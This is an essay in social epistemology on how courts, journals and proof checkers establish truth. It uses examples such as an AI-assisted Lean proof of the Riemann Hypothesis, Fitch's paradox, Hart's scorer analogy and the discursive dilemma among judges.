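# Truth as a social process: how courts, peer review and formal verification establish what no single person knows

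## What it means for an institution to establish a truth

Courts, scientific journals and proof-checking programs settle questions for people who cannot check the answers themselves. Philosophers study how they do this in social epistemology, the branch of the theory of knowledge concerned with how people find things out with the help of others or despite them.

A jury convicts a man of a burglary that none of the jurors saw. A journal publishes an experiment that its referees, the outside experts who advise the editor, did not repeat. A computer accepts a proof of 17 million lines that nobody has read.

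On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the prime numbers. He had found it with the company's model Claude, and he published it only as code for Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments step by step. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The next day the Lean community and the community behind its shared library, Mathlib, issued a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They expressed full confidence in the proof and looked forward to the work of explaining its ideas. That work had barely begun. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes independent machine checks that all passed and a 265-page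 draft guide for human readers. The guide does not yet prove thirteen hypotheses on which the main step of its argument depends.

People treat the conclusions of the jury, the journal and the program as established, but it is less clear whether each is a discovery, a decision or a bit of both.

### Truth, belief and error

A statement is true if things are as it describes them, though philosophers disagree about what more there is to say. "He broke into the shop" is true if he did, whatever the jury thinks. To believe a statement is to take it to be true, and people believe many false statements. To accept a statement is to treat it as settled for some purpose, with or without believing it. For example, a bookmaker who pays out on the official result of a match accepts that result, even if he privately thinks poor refereeing made it undeserved.

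Knowledge takes more than a true belief. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of someone who decides whether it is raining by tossing a coin and happens to be right. Almost no philosopher would call that knowledge, though they have argued at length about what is missing. One candidate is justification, the ability to give a reason. Another is warrant, which the encyclopedia defines as being well placed to know, even without being able to explain why. "Warrant" is also used more broadly for whatever makes it reasonable to believe a statement or act on it, whether or not the statement is true. The broader sense suits institutions better because people who rely on a verdict can seldom recite the evidence behind it. It also allows for warranted mistakes, since a careful jury that hears a well-rehearsed liar may have good reason to believe something false.

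A method's reliability is how often it gets the right answer. A method that answers yes-or-no questions can make two kinds of error. Convicting an innocent person or publishing a false finding is a false positive. Acquitting a guilty person or rejecting a sound paper is a false negative. Reducing one kind of error often increases the other. For example, a court that acquitted everyone would never convict an innocent person, but it would also free every guilty one.

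The share of a court's convictions that are wrong is easy to misread because it depends on whom prosecutors charge as well as on the court's accuracy. Suppose a court convicts 95% of guilty defendants and 5% of innocent ones. If 900 out of 1,000 defendants are guilty, the court convicts 855 guilty people and 5 innocent ones, so about one conviction in 170 is wrong. If prosecutors are less selective and only 500 are guilty, it convicts 475 guilty people and 25 innocent ones, so one conviction in 20 is wrong, even though the court's accuracy hasn't changed.

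In 2026, baseball players could for the first time appeal an umpire's call to an automated system, which overturned 54% of the calls they challenged (Blum, 2026, *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut*). This figure does not measure how often umpires are wrong overall, because players mostly challenge calls they think are wrong, and it leaves out every call that nobody contested.

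### The lone knower

For most of the modern history of the theory of knowledge, philosophers wrote little about institutions, because they started with one person weighing the evidence in front of him and believing accordingly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology* traces this approach to René Descartes, who in 1637 proposed to reach the truth by applying his own reason to his own ideas. Half a century later, John Locke likewise refused to count "other men's opinions floating in one's brain" as knowledge. The Royal Society of London, founded in 1660 to promote science, took as its motto *Nullius in verba*, roughly "take no one's word for it".

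Nobody has ever acquired all their knowledge alone, not even Descartes. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that he consulted many people about the *Meditations*, in which he presents himself as rebuilding all knowledge by himself.

Most of what anyone believes comes from testimony. In philosophy, the word covers any report that one person gives to another, including textbooks and weather forecasts as well as sworn evidence. People know their own dates of birth only by testimony. Believing something on the strength of evidence that others have and you lack is called epistemic dependence. The philosopher C. A. J. Coady stressed how far this dependence goes, noting that many people have never seen a baby born and most have never examined the circulation of the blood (quoted in the 2015 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology*, 2001).

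Coady was arguing against David Hume, who thought that people may trust testimony because they have often checked it and found it true. Coady replied that nobody has checked nearly enough testimony for that. Young children are an even harder case for Hume, since they must trust much of what they are told before they have the language to check any of it. Thomas Reid, Hume's contemporary, held instead that people may believe what others tell them unless they have some reason for doubt. His critics reasonably object that this would permit gullibility. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey imagines a man who finds a diary that an alien has dropped in the woods, written in what looks like English. He has no reason to distrust the alien, but it would be odd to say that he may therefore believe the diary.

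Airport passengers know nothing about the person announcing the gate numbers, yet they are surely right to walk to the gate. Presumably they trust the airport rather than the person speaking. This example counts against the compromise view, which requires only evidence that the particular speaker is reliable.

Hume and Reid both had in mind a report that passes from a person who knows to a person who doesn't, as at the airport, where someone knows which gate the plane is at. Institutions often do not work that way. In the burglary trial, one witness may have seen a van while a technician matched a fingerprint, and nobody held the conclusion with all its grounds until the jury combined the evidence. With Alpöge's proof, it is doubtful that anybody holds all the grounds even now.

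### Making true, certifying and settling

The word "establish" has three meanings here. An institution may make a statement true, certify it as true, or settle it so that people can act.

One way an institution can establish a truth is by making it true. In *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* (1975), the philosopher John Searle used the name "declarations" for utterances that bring about the state of affairs they describe, such as "You're fired" or "I resign". They nearly always depend on an institution in which the speaker holds the right position. When a person with the power to appoint a chairman appoints one, the appointment makes that person chairman, so it can't be wrong about who the chairman is.

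Verdicts and umpires' calls are declarations that also make factual claims. Searle observed that "you are out" and "you are guilty" can be true or false, since the fielder either tagged the runner off base or did not. Yet once any appeal has failed, the runner is out for baseball purposes "regardless of the facts in the case". Searle's explanation was that arguments have to end so that the next thing can happen, such as the side leaving the field or the prisoner going to jail or going home. He also noted that a judge, a juror or an umpire can lie in giving a decision, but someone who declares war cannot, because there is no earlier fact to misreport.

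An umpire settles whether the runner is out, but does not make it true that the fielder tagged him. Certification is an institution's public declaration that a statement has passed its checks, and it need not settle anything. When a journal certifies a finding, rival scientists remain free to dispute it. A coin toss before a football match settles who kicks off but certifies nothing. A guilty verdict both certifies and settles, which is perhaps why people confuse the two.

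The Lean and Mathlib communities wrote "We hereby certify" in their statement on the Riemann Hypothesis. "Hereby" marks a declaration, and this one made the proof a certified proof. But if the hypothesis is true, it was already true on 19 November, before the communities issued their statement.

### Three claims about institutions

Arguments about courts, journals and proof checkers tend to mix up three claims, and naming each one separately clears up much of the confusion.

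The *constitutive claim* is that an institution's procedure makes a statement true. *Calling Balls and Strikes* (Tallarita, 2026) retells a folk version of it, in which three umpires discuss their work. One calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third insists that "they ain't nothing till I call them". The rulebook partly supports the third umpire, since it defines a strike as "a legal pitch when so called by the umpire". But the same definition also lists the circumstances that make a pitch a strike, such as the ball passing through the strike zone. Tallarita, a law professor, sides with none of the three. He argues that umpires interpret the game in light of shared practices and unwritten principles, and that there are good calls and bad ones. If the third umpire were right, he could never make a bad call. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made a similar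 distinction for courts. *Hart on Judicial Discretion* explains that he accepted that judges have some discretion, but denied that it turns adjudication into "scorer's discretion", a game in which the score is whatever the scorer decides.

The *collective knowledge claim* is that a group can know something that none of its members knows. A household in which everyone has seen that the bin is full doesn't qualify, because each person knows it too. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science offers a better possible example: a company whose machines are so complicated that no employee understands every part, though the company knows how they work and keeps building them. Another possible example is the classification of finite simple groups, a mathematical theorem whose proof runs to tens of thousands of pages. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, no human had fully understood the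 proof when a start-up announced a computer-checked version in the autumn of 2026.

The *reliance claim* is that a procedure's output can give outsiders better grounds for belief than any individual's own judgement would. It requires some reason to think that the procedure errs less often than a person would, so it may hold for one court and fail for another. The claim does not require that groups have minds or that procedures can create facts.

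An election count shows how independent the claims are. Suppose 200 clerks each count one box of ballots, enter the total and go home. Software adds the totals overnight, and an official announces the winner in the morning.

One voter accepts only the reliance claim. She thinks the announcement is a far better guide to who won than her own impression of the campaign, but that a recount could prove it wrong. She also thinks that only people know things, so nobody knew at midnight who had won. Her neighbour accepts only the collective knowledge claim. He is willing to say that the election office knew the result at midnight, when no clerk did, but he doesn't trust its announcements because he believes that officials in his country lie about results. A cynic accepts only the constitutive claim, believing that "winning" just means that the official reads out your name and that the counting is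 for show. All three can agree that the announcement gives the winner a right to the office, but they disagree about how it is connected to the ballots.

The same separation helps with the Riemann Hypothesis. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that Alpöge's code is not a proof, because a proof must be something people can share, understand and gain insight from. Even if they are right about what counts as a proof, the Lean check could still give an outsider excellent grounds for believing that the hypothesis is true, which is all the reliance claim requires.

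### From the individual to the social

The phrase "social epistemology" came from librarians. Jesse Shera used it for the study of how knowledge moves through a society, and credited his colleague Margaret Egan. The arguments that made it a subject for philosophers began in the 1960s and 1970s with historians and sociologists who doubted that science was the disinterested pursuit of truth it appeared to be. David Bloor proposed explaining scientists' beliefs by social causes whether or not the beliefs were true. Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar went further. According to the 2015 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, they held that scientists "construct" facts rather than discover them, and that a statement becomes a fact when people stop contesting it. This is close to the constitutive claim, applied to the whole of science.

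Philosophers began to address this question in the mid-1980s. In 1987 the journal *Synthese* published a special issue on social epistemology with papers by Alvin Goldman and Steve Fuller, who later took the subject in opposite directions. Goldman kept truth as the goal in an approach he called "veritistic". In *Knowledge in a Social World* (1999), he judged practices such as trial procedures and scientific credit by how much they increase true belief. Fuller stayed closer to the sociologists and founded the journal *Social Epistemology*, also in 1987. In the most extreme version of the sociological tradition, "knowledge" means whatever a community believes or has built into its institutions, and the task is to explain how that happened. Most philosophers followed Goldman. Coady's book on testimony appeared in 1992, and around the same time Margaret Gilbert was working on group belief and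 Philip Kitcher on how scientists divide their labour.

The two camps still argue over who belongs in the history. In a late 2023 note on a 2019 article from the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective, an editor complained that the newly updated Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry mentioned Fuller only once and gave the wrong year for his journal. The entry now gives the right year and cites Fuller's 1988 book.

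An obvious objection to Goldman's programme is that nobody can measure a court's accuracy without some other way of telling who was guilty, and anyone who had such a way would hardly need the court. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology* offers two replies. Sometimes mathematics alone can show that one way of pooling opinions is more accurate than another, and sometimes better evidence turns up later. Medieval courts gave up trial by ordeal partly because, after an ordeal had "proved" someone guilty, other people confessed to the crime or new witnesses came forward.

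The ordeal supports Goldman's view. A sociologist can explain why people accepted the ordeal and why they stopped, but without the idea of a false verdict it is hard to say why stopping was an improvement. The reply from later evidence, however, works only where such evidence turns up, and in most cases nobody confesses afterwards. This limit affects every error rate that anyone has measured for a court.

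## Making a statement true and treating it as true

The procedures of courts and journals do not make statements true. The argument for this is called the argument from error. If a procedure made statements true, every statement that passed it would be true, but courts have convicted people of burglaries they did not commit, and journals have published false findings.

Someone who holds the constitutive claim will dispute the examples. When an appeal court clears a man whom a jury convicted, they will say, we see only one verdict followed by another, and he may have been guilty until the appeal and innocent afterwards. His legal status did change on the day of the appeal, but the appeal couldn't change who committed the burglary, which was over before either court sat. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made the same point about the shape of the Earth. Sankey explains in *Putnam's Internal Realism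 in Retrospect* that it may be reasonable to accept that the Earth is flat at one time and not at another, but this can't be true at one time and false at another unless the Earth changes shape.

The claim that a social process makes a statement true therefore has to rest on something broader than a single official decision. Some sociologists have looked to the settled agreement of a whole scientific community, and some philosophers to the agreement people would reach if they could inquire without limit.

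### What the sociologists explained

David Bloor and Barry Barnes argued that scholars should explain true and false beliefs by the same kinds of cause, a methodological rule known as the symmetry postulate. The rule is sensible. A historian who wants to know why a jury believed a witness will ask about his manner, his standing in the town and the skill of the lawyer who questioned him, whether or not he was lying. Her explanation of the jury's belief does not show that there is no fact about whether he lied.

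The method can easily lead to a much bolder conclusion. In *Social Aspects of Scientific Knowledge*, Niiniluoto complains that in studying laboratories, Bruno Latour went from not assuming that science is rational to assuming that it is not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Latour and Steve Woolgar reached the bolder conclusion that facts come into being when controversies end.

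People can settle whether a statement is true without their agreement making it true. Probably the best argument that agreement does make it true is that scientists who disagree about whether a substance exists cannot cite its existence as a reason to agree, and say it was there all along only after the argument ends. Jurors likewise cannot offer a man's guilt as evidence of his guilt. This limits the reasons they can give during the argument, but it does not follow that he became guilty when the argument stopped.

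Latour accepted the consequences at least once. Researchers who examined the mummy of Ramses II concluded that the pharaoh, who died in 1213 BC, had probably died of tuberculosis. Latour objected that this was impossible because Robert Koch did not discover the bacillus until the 1880s. "Before Koch, the bacillus had no real existence," he wrote. Goldman (2009) quotes this passage second-hand, from other critics, in *Social Epistemology: Theory and Applications*, and asks what happens to a bacillus if scientists come to believe in it and later change their minds. If 273 biochemists accept it and 271 do not, and five more sceptics who were lost in the woods then turn up alive, does the sceptics' new majority mean that the bacillus never existed?

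The philosopher André Kukla distinguishes two things that "constructing" a fact can mean. People may cause the fact, as builders cause there to be a wall, or the fact may be only a fact about what people do. Koch did not construct the pharaoh's illness in either sense. Goldman points out that the sociologists take great care to describe laboratories accurately, which is hard to explain if there is nothing to get right. The claim that agreement creates facts also fails by its own standard, since it would become a fact only when people stopped contesting it, and they have not.

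### The end of inquiry

Charles Sanders Peirce, the American founder of pragmatism, would have agreed with all these objections. In *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878), he defined truth as the opinion "fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate". His example was the speed of light, which astronomers and physicists measured by different methods. Their results differed at first but converged as each method improved. Peirce thought the answers to any clear question would converge in the same way if people carried the inquiry far enough.

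Peirce did not think any existing community could make a statement true by accepting it. He allowed that people might perversely accept an arbitrary proposition for as long as the human race lasted. It would still be false, and another species with a talent for investigation might one day find that out. Peirce's community differs from any journal's board because, as Niiniluoto notes, it has future and merely possible members as well as living ones.

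Peirce considered the objection that some facts, such as the contents of lost books, have left no trace. He replied that nobody can be sure what ten thousand more years of science would recover, and that people had recently learned what distant stars are made of, which had once seemed impossible. His reply is more a hope than an argument, and in one version of the essay he calls the convergence of opinion a "great hope". *Truth as Sort of Epistemic* (Wright, 2000) quotes a version that calls it a "great law" instead.

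Peirce's friend William James, in *Pragmatism* (1907), came closer to describing how people live with institutions. He said that truth lives mostly "on a credit system". His audience believed the object on the wall was a clock without having seen its works, and their belief passed, as banknotes do, because nobody refused it. But James insisted that somebody must have checked some beliefs directly, or the system would collapse like a bank with no cash. This explains well why people rely on textbooks and verdicts, but James also meant it as an account of truth itself. He held that truth "is made" through experience, much as judges make new law out of old law and a new case. He also held that nobody could say what makes a belief true beyond its being open to successful checking.

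A belief can be widely accepted and still be false, just as a bank can have plenty of willing customers and no cash. James admitted that Ptolemy's astronomy, which put the Earth at the centre of the universe, had served people well for centuries and was "absolutely" false. He added that when later experience corrects an old belief about the past, the corrected account was already true, even though no past thinker had reached it. He thereby gave up the idea that a belief is true for as long as people accept it.

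Putnam offered the most careful version in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981). He called truth "an idealization of rational acceptability" and compared ideal conditions for judging a statement to a frictionless surface, which nobody can produce. Many readers took him to mean one final state of science in which people could answer every question. In 1990 he denied this and said good conditions vary with the statement. To judge whether there is a chair in his study, for example, he should be in the study, sober and with the lights on. In Wright's formulation of the resulting view, a statement is true if and only if people would believe it if they appraised it under sufficiently good conditions for that statement.

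Even if the formula is right, it does not settle which side explains the other. Having the lights on is a good condition because it lets people see whether the chair is there. The chair's presence explains why they would believe in it, and it seems backwards to explain its presence by what they would believe.

The older picture, with its single end of inquiry, has a stranger problem, which the philosopher Alvin Plantinga discovered. On this picture, "true" means "what people would believe if inquiry were complete". If inquiry could be complete without people believing that it was, the statement "inquiry is complete" would then be true but fail this definition. So the definition guarantees that people would believe the statement if inquiry were complete. But the definition requires nothing more for the statement to be true, so it implies that inquiry is complete today. Wright shows that Putnam's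 version blocks this argument unless the conditions that are good for judging some statement are also good for judging whether those conditions hold.

Putnam gave up the view in the 1990s. His example was Lizzie Borden, whom a Massachusetts jury acquitted in 1893 of murdering her father and stepmother. Perhaps nobody will ever be able to establish whether she did it. If it is true that she did, Putnam wrote, what makes it true is "simply that Lizzie Borden killed her parents with an axe". Wright thinks Putnam conceded more than he had to, because a philosopher can accept the commonsense point that evidence may be missing here and now, and still deny that a statement can be true when no evidence for it is possible.

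### If every truth can be known

A short proof, the Church-Fitch argument, threatens even that modest position. It starts from the principle that, for every truth, somebody can know it, and concludes that, for every truth, somebody at some time does know it. The logician Frederic Fitch learned of the proof from an anonymous referee in 1945 and published it in 1963. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch's Paradox of Knowability* (2002), nobody discovered until 2005 that the referee was Alonzo Church, one of the founders of theoretical computer science.

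Let *p* be "the burglar had an odd number of coins in his pocket", and suppose that *p* is true but nobody ever counts the coins. Write K*p* for "somebody at some time knows that *p*", ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", → for "if … then", ◇ for "possibly" and □ for "necessarily". The principle is that every true statement can be known, or *q* → ◇K*q* for every statement *q*.

1. *p* ∧ ¬K*p*. The number was odd, and nobody ever knows that it was.
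2. ◇K(*p* ∧ ¬K*p*). Line 1 is true, so by the principle somebody could know it.
3. K(*p* ∧ ¬K*p*). Suppose, to see what follows, that somebody does know it.
4. K*p* ∧ K¬K*p*. Anyone who knows the whole of line 1 knows both halves.
5. K*p* ∧ ¬K*p*. People can know only what is true, so the second half is true. Somebody knows that the number was odd, and nobody does. This is a contradiction.
6. ¬K(*p* ∧ ¬K*p*). The supposition in line 3 is therefore false.
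7. □¬K(*p* ∧ ¬K*p*), and so ¬◇K(*p* ∧ ¬K*p*). Lines 3 to 6 used nothing except logic and the meaning of "know", so the result holds in every possible situation. Nobody could know line 1.
8. ¬∃*p*(*p* ∧ ¬K*p*). Line 7 contradicts line 2, so line 1 must go, whatever *p* is. There is no truth that nobody ever knows.
9. ∀*p*(*p* → K*p*). For every truth, somebody at some time knows it.

This is absurd, since nobody counted the coins. The same problem arises if the number was even. Those who want to keep the principle must weaken it or find a fault in the proof.

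The philosopher Timothy Williamson pointed out that the last step fails in intuitionistic logic, in which ruling out that a statement is false is not enough to show that it is true. A believer in the principle who adopts this logic can stop at line 8 and still say, without contradiction, that not all truths are known. But the same logic leads from line 8 to the result that if nobody ever knows that the number of coins was odd, then it was not odd. Likewise, if nobody ever knows that it was not odd, then it was not "not odd". So the believer must deny that there are any questions that nobody ever decides, which is strange for ordinary facts such as the number of coins in a pocket, even if it suits mathematics.

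Dorothy Edgington proposed that someone in one possible situation could know a truth about another. If nobody counted the coins in our situation, a person who counted them in another possible situation could still know that the number in ours was odd. Williamson asked how this person could have a thought about exactly our situation, since she has no contact with it and would mean her own if she said "the actual situation".

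Michael Dummett and Neil Tennant both restricted the principle. Dummett applied it only to basic statements, which excludes line 1 because it joins two statements. Tennant excluded only statements that nobody could know without contradiction. Critics called this restriction special pleading, because its main purpose is to escape the proof. Tennant replied that the real dispute is over whether some truths are unknowable because of their subject matter, and that truths made unknowable by logic alone are a side issue. His reply seems fair, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no consensus on whether the proof goes wrong or, if it does, where.

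Even a successful repair of the principle wouldn't show that a court or a journal makes statements true. The repaired principle would imply that somebody could have found out that the number of coins is odd, but not that finding out makes it odd. And those who appeal to an ideal end of inquiry already accept that real institutions, which are far from that ideal, can be wrong.

### Facts that people do make

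Some facts do depend on acceptance. John Searle called these institutional facts and contrasted them with brute facts, which hold whatever people accept. It is an institutional fact that two people are married or that a man has been convicted of murder, but a brute fact that he fired the gun. Searle's formula for institutional facts was "X counts as Y in context C". For example, a jury foreman saying "guilty" counts as a conviction in a properly constituted court.

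People can be wrong even about institutional facts. A wedding is void if the groom already has a wife, however many guests attend, and a forged banknote remains a forgery even if every shopkeeper accepts it. People accept a general rule about what counts as money or marriage, and whether a particular note or wedding qualifies depends on that rule, even if everybody thinks otherwise. James's banknote analogy needs the same correction.

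On Niiniluoto's institutional account, a proposition is part of scientific knowledge at a given time if the scientific community then accepts it as true. On this definition, acceptance makes quantum mechanics part of the scientific knowledge of 2026, but it does not make electrons behave as the theory describes. Niiniluoto recognizes that agreement alone is not enough for knowledge, so he also requires the community to have tested the proposition critically and found it the best available.

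### Final but not infallible

The law itself is a harder case than the burglary, since legal rules exist only because people accept them. If nobody can appeal the highest court's ruling on what the law is, what could it mean to say that the court got it wrong? H. L. A. Hart answered with his comparison to a game in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961).

He imagines a game whose players have always kept score themselves, with occasional quarrels. They appoint a scorer whose rulings are final. A player who disagrees can then do nothing about it, and "the score is what the scorer says it is". But the scoring rule has not changed, and the scorer's job is to apply it. The scorer may make an honest mistake, or be drunk, and record a run when the batsman never moved. The players could add a right of appeal, but appeals must stop somewhere, and whoever makes the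 final ruling can also be wrong.

Hart compares ordinary cricket with "scorer's discretion", a game in which the only rule is whatever the scorer chooses. A player who announced the score in that game could only be predicting the scorer's ruling, whereas a player in ordinary cricket applies the same rule as the scorer, but without authority. Hart can therefore say that a scorer's rulings in cricket are final but not infallible, and he says the same of courts. He concedes that courts make law where the rules are vague, and that they have far more power to do so than a scorer has. He also accepts that if scorers ignored the rule often enough and the players put up with it, the game would no longer be cricket and would become scorer's discretion.

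Hart's argument applies even more strongly to findings of fact. If judges can be wrong about rules that exist only because people accept them, they can surely be wrong about who broke into a shop.

John Rawls drew a related distinction in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), which he applied to fair outcomes but which also works for true ones. A perfect procedure has an independent standard for the right result and a method that is sure to reach it. For example, a cake will be divided equally if the person who cuts it takes the last slice. An imperfect procedure has such a standard but no sure method, and Rawls's example was the criminal trial. A pure procedure has no independent standard, so any result is right if people followed the rules, as in fair gambling or a coin toss for the kick-off. The constitutive claim treats courts, journals and proof checkers as pure procedures, but each is only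 partly so.

| Institution | What its decision makes true | What its decision can get wrong | Rawls's category for the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court | The defendant is a convicted burglar | Whether he broke into the shop | Imperfect |
| Journal | The finding is part of the published record | Whether the finding is correct | Imperfect |
| Proof checker | The proof has the status of a checked proof | Whether the theorem follows from the axioms | Perfect by design, imperfect if the software or hardware is faulty |
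| Proof checker | As above | Whether the formal theorem answers the question people meant to ask | Imperfect |

### Judging institutions by their results

Goldman compares imperfect procedures by their veritistic value, meaning how much true belief they produce, which depends on how confident people are in the truth. If a man did break into the shop, it is better to be 90% confident that he did than 70%, better to be 70% confident than undecided, and worst to be sure that he didn't.

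Suppose the public is undecided about a case, giving each side a probability of 0.5 of being right, and moves to 0.9 in favour of whatever the court finds. A correct verdict then brings people 0.4 closer to the truth, and a mistaken one takes them 0.4 further away. If the court is right in 90 cases out of 100, the average gain is 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.32. If it is right in 60, the gain falls to 0.08, and if it is right in only 50, which is no better than chance, the gain is zero.

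Goldman also applies the test to rules about speech. British libel law used to require newspapers to prove what they had printed. The European edition of the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Saudi Arabia was monitoring prominent bank accounts for payments to terrorists, but it could not prove this in open court because the monitoring was secret. In 2006 the Law Lords, then Britain's highest court, accepted the newspaper's argument that the article was in the public interest. A strict rule of proof keeps out false stories, but it also keeps out true ones that nobody can prove, and a follower of Goldman would want to know which effect is larger.

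Critics who doubt that anyone can measure a court's accuracy also object that the later evidence Goldman appeals to comes through institutions too. When a DNA test clears a prisoner, a laboratory has contradicted a court, and nobody has compared either one's finding with the burglary itself. But people check thermometers against other thermometers, and this is no reason to think that thermometers create the temperature. When methods that work in different ways agree, as Peirce's measurements of light did, the simplest explanation is usually that they are responding to the same thing.

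A relativist may call this circular, because it uses some methods of inquiry to justify others. Goldman answers that condemning circular arguments assumes there are facts about which arguments are good, which relativists deny. This reply works against relativists, but not against a sceptic who doubts every method and asserts nothing.

Goldman likened social epistemology to civil engineering. It would work out how a given design for an institution affects people's beliefs, and society would decide which effects it wants. Collin (2013) replies in *Two Kinds of Social Epistemology* that engineers can draw on established physics, whereas social epistemology has no generally accepted theory of how institutions produce knowledge. For example, nobody can yet calculate how much more accurate a court would become if its jurors could question the witnesses.

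## Conclusions that no single member of a group holds

An institution that can't make a statement true might still know something that none of its members knows. The best-known argument for this starts from a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors. The paper reported how often a beam of light produced charmed particles, which decay almost at once and leave only short tracks.

*Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) describes how 99 physicists produced a single paper, based on an account by William Bugg, one of the 99. Building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps another 50. The physicists then split into five groups and went through more than two million photographs to find 47 charm events. Many of them would not have known how the team had arrived at a given number in the paper. All were experimentalists, so none could have revised the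 theory if the results had required it.

Set out step by step, Hardwig's argument runs as follows.

1. No author has all the evidence for the result.
2. The result is nonetheless a piece of knowledge.
3. If it is a piece of knowledge, someone or something knows it.
4. So either a person can know the result without having the evidence for it, or the team knows it and no individual does.

One could deny that the result is knowledge, but Hardwig thought this would take courage, since much of modern science depends on the same kind of teamwork. He left readers to choose between the two conclusions, but suspected they might prefer to say that the community is what knows, because this preserves the old idea that a knower must understand a statement and hold the evidence for it.

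It is not obvious that such conclusions require a special account of knowledge, since people know their own dates of birth through testimony and hardly anyone finds that mysterious. Niiniluoto notes that Goldman's *Knowledge in a Social World* treats knowers almost entirely as individuals. On this approach, individual knowledge and testimony may be enough to explain the physics paper.

Hardwig's simplified version of the case fits this reading. In it, a person he calls D accepts the premises on the word of colleagues but puts them together himself, and another person, E, takes D's word for the conclusion. D is much like a juror who hears one witness describe a van and another match a fingerprint. If his colleagues know what they tell him, D can know the conclusion through ordinary testimony and a little reasoning, and so can E. The two conclusions are also compatible. *Group agency and epistemic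 dependency* argues that crediting a group with a belief does not mean denying it to individuals, who can rely on the group as they would on an expert. Showing that a group can know what no member knows requires a case with nobody in D's position.

### When a group makes up its mind

Most philosophers assume that a group can know something only if it can believe it, or do something similar. The simplest view is that a group knows whatever most of its members know. An example in LSE's *Who Knows?* challenges this view. Criminal courts normally exclude hearsay, or second-hand reports. If every juror had heard a reliable piece of hearsay, they might all know that the defendant was guilty while the court had no proper grounds for saying so. Kallestrup's *Knowledge-Qua in Groups* responds to such objections by developing the idea of knowledge that a person has in a particular role.

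Margaret Gilbert argued that a group believes a statement if its members have each openly expressed their willingness to accept it together "as a body", and all of them know this. A committee can therefore believe something that no member believes. Niiniluoto adds that for the group to know the statement, the statement must also be true and the group must have a justification for it. Gilbert suggested that this justification might be a reason that the members jointly accept.

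Jennifer Lackey objects that Gilbert's account lets groups choose what to believe. She imagines a tobacco company whose directors all know smoking is dangerous. To protect profits, they agree that the company's official position will be that smoking is safe. On Gilbert's account, the company believes smoking is safe, but Lackey says it is lying.

A defender of Gilbert can reply that the company only accepts the statement, and can't know it because it is false. The worse problem is that, on Gilbert's account, the company also doesn't know that smoking is dangerous, because the directors have not jointly accepted it. A company could then avoid knowing things by refusing to record them in its minutes, which would make it far too easy to escape blame.

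Lackey's own account of justified group belief requires that enough of the members who run the group justifiably hold the belief, and that the belief would survive if they pooled their evidence. This account handles the tobacco company case, but it has difficulty explaining shared passwords. If eight people each know one character of a password and can open a safe together, it seems natural to say that the group knows the password, although no member has any belief about what the whole password is.

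### A verdict that every judge rejects

Groups that need reasons as well as conclusions can face a problem that individuals can usually avoid. Suppose the owner of the burgled shop sues the firm that maintained his alarm. The firm is liable if it owed him a duty of care, it was careless, and its carelessness caused his loss. Three judges hear the case, and each rejects a different condition.

| | Did the firm owe a duty? | Was it careless? | Did that cause the loss? | Is it liable? |
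|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Judge B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Judge C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 | No, 3–0 |

If the judges vote on each condition and apply the law to the results, the court finds the firm liable, although all three judges think it is not. If they vote only on liability, the firm wins, although a majority of the judges accepts each condition for liability. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager called this the doctrinal paradox. The philosopher Philip Pettit, who noticed that it can arise in any group that gives reasons, called it the discursive dilemma.

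In *Arizona v. Fulminante* (1991), five of the nine US Supreme Court justices would have let a murder conviction stand on their own views of the case. Four thought the defendant's confession was not coerced, and the fifth thought it was coerced but made no difference to the verdict. Yet one majority held that the confession was coerced, and a different majority held that it might have made a difference, so the defendant got a new trial. Anthony Kennedy, one of the four, had accepted the finding of coercion although he disagreed with it.

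Christian List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no clever voting rule can remove the problem. They assumed that a group's method of forming its views should meet four conditions:

- It works for any combination of views, as long as each member's own views are complete and consistent.
- It counts every member equally.
- The group's answer on each statement depends only on what the members think of that statement, and the same pattern of votes has the same effect whatever the statement is.
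- The group's own views are complete and consistent, and include whatever follows from them.

No method meets all four requirements if a group of two or more members has to judge at least two conditions and whether they all hold.

The proof for three judges is short. Under these assumptions, the court's answer on any statement depends only on how many judges accept it. If two judges accept a statement, the third accepts its opposite, and the court must accept exactly one of the two statements. So either two votes are enough and one is not, or one vote is enough and two are not.

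If two votes are enough for the court to accept a statement, the votes in the table commit the court to all three conditions, and so to liability, which no judge accepts. The same can happen if one vote is enough. Suppose each judge accepts a different condition and rejects the other two. The court must then accept all three conditions, and therefore liability, which again no judge accepts.

Suppose all three judges think that the firm owed a duty but was not careless. No judge votes for "The firm owed no duty" or "The firm is liable", so the court accepts both. But the firm cannot be liable if it owed no duty, so the court has contradicted itself.

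A group has to give something up to keep its views consistent, unless its members happen never to disagree in a way that makes the majority's views contradict each other. A court that votes on the conditions and deduces the verdict treats the verdict differently from other statements, while a court that votes only on verdicts has no collective view about the reasons. A court could also let one judge decide everything. List and Pettit concluded that a group that wants a consistent set of views over time must sometimes take a position that most of its members reject.

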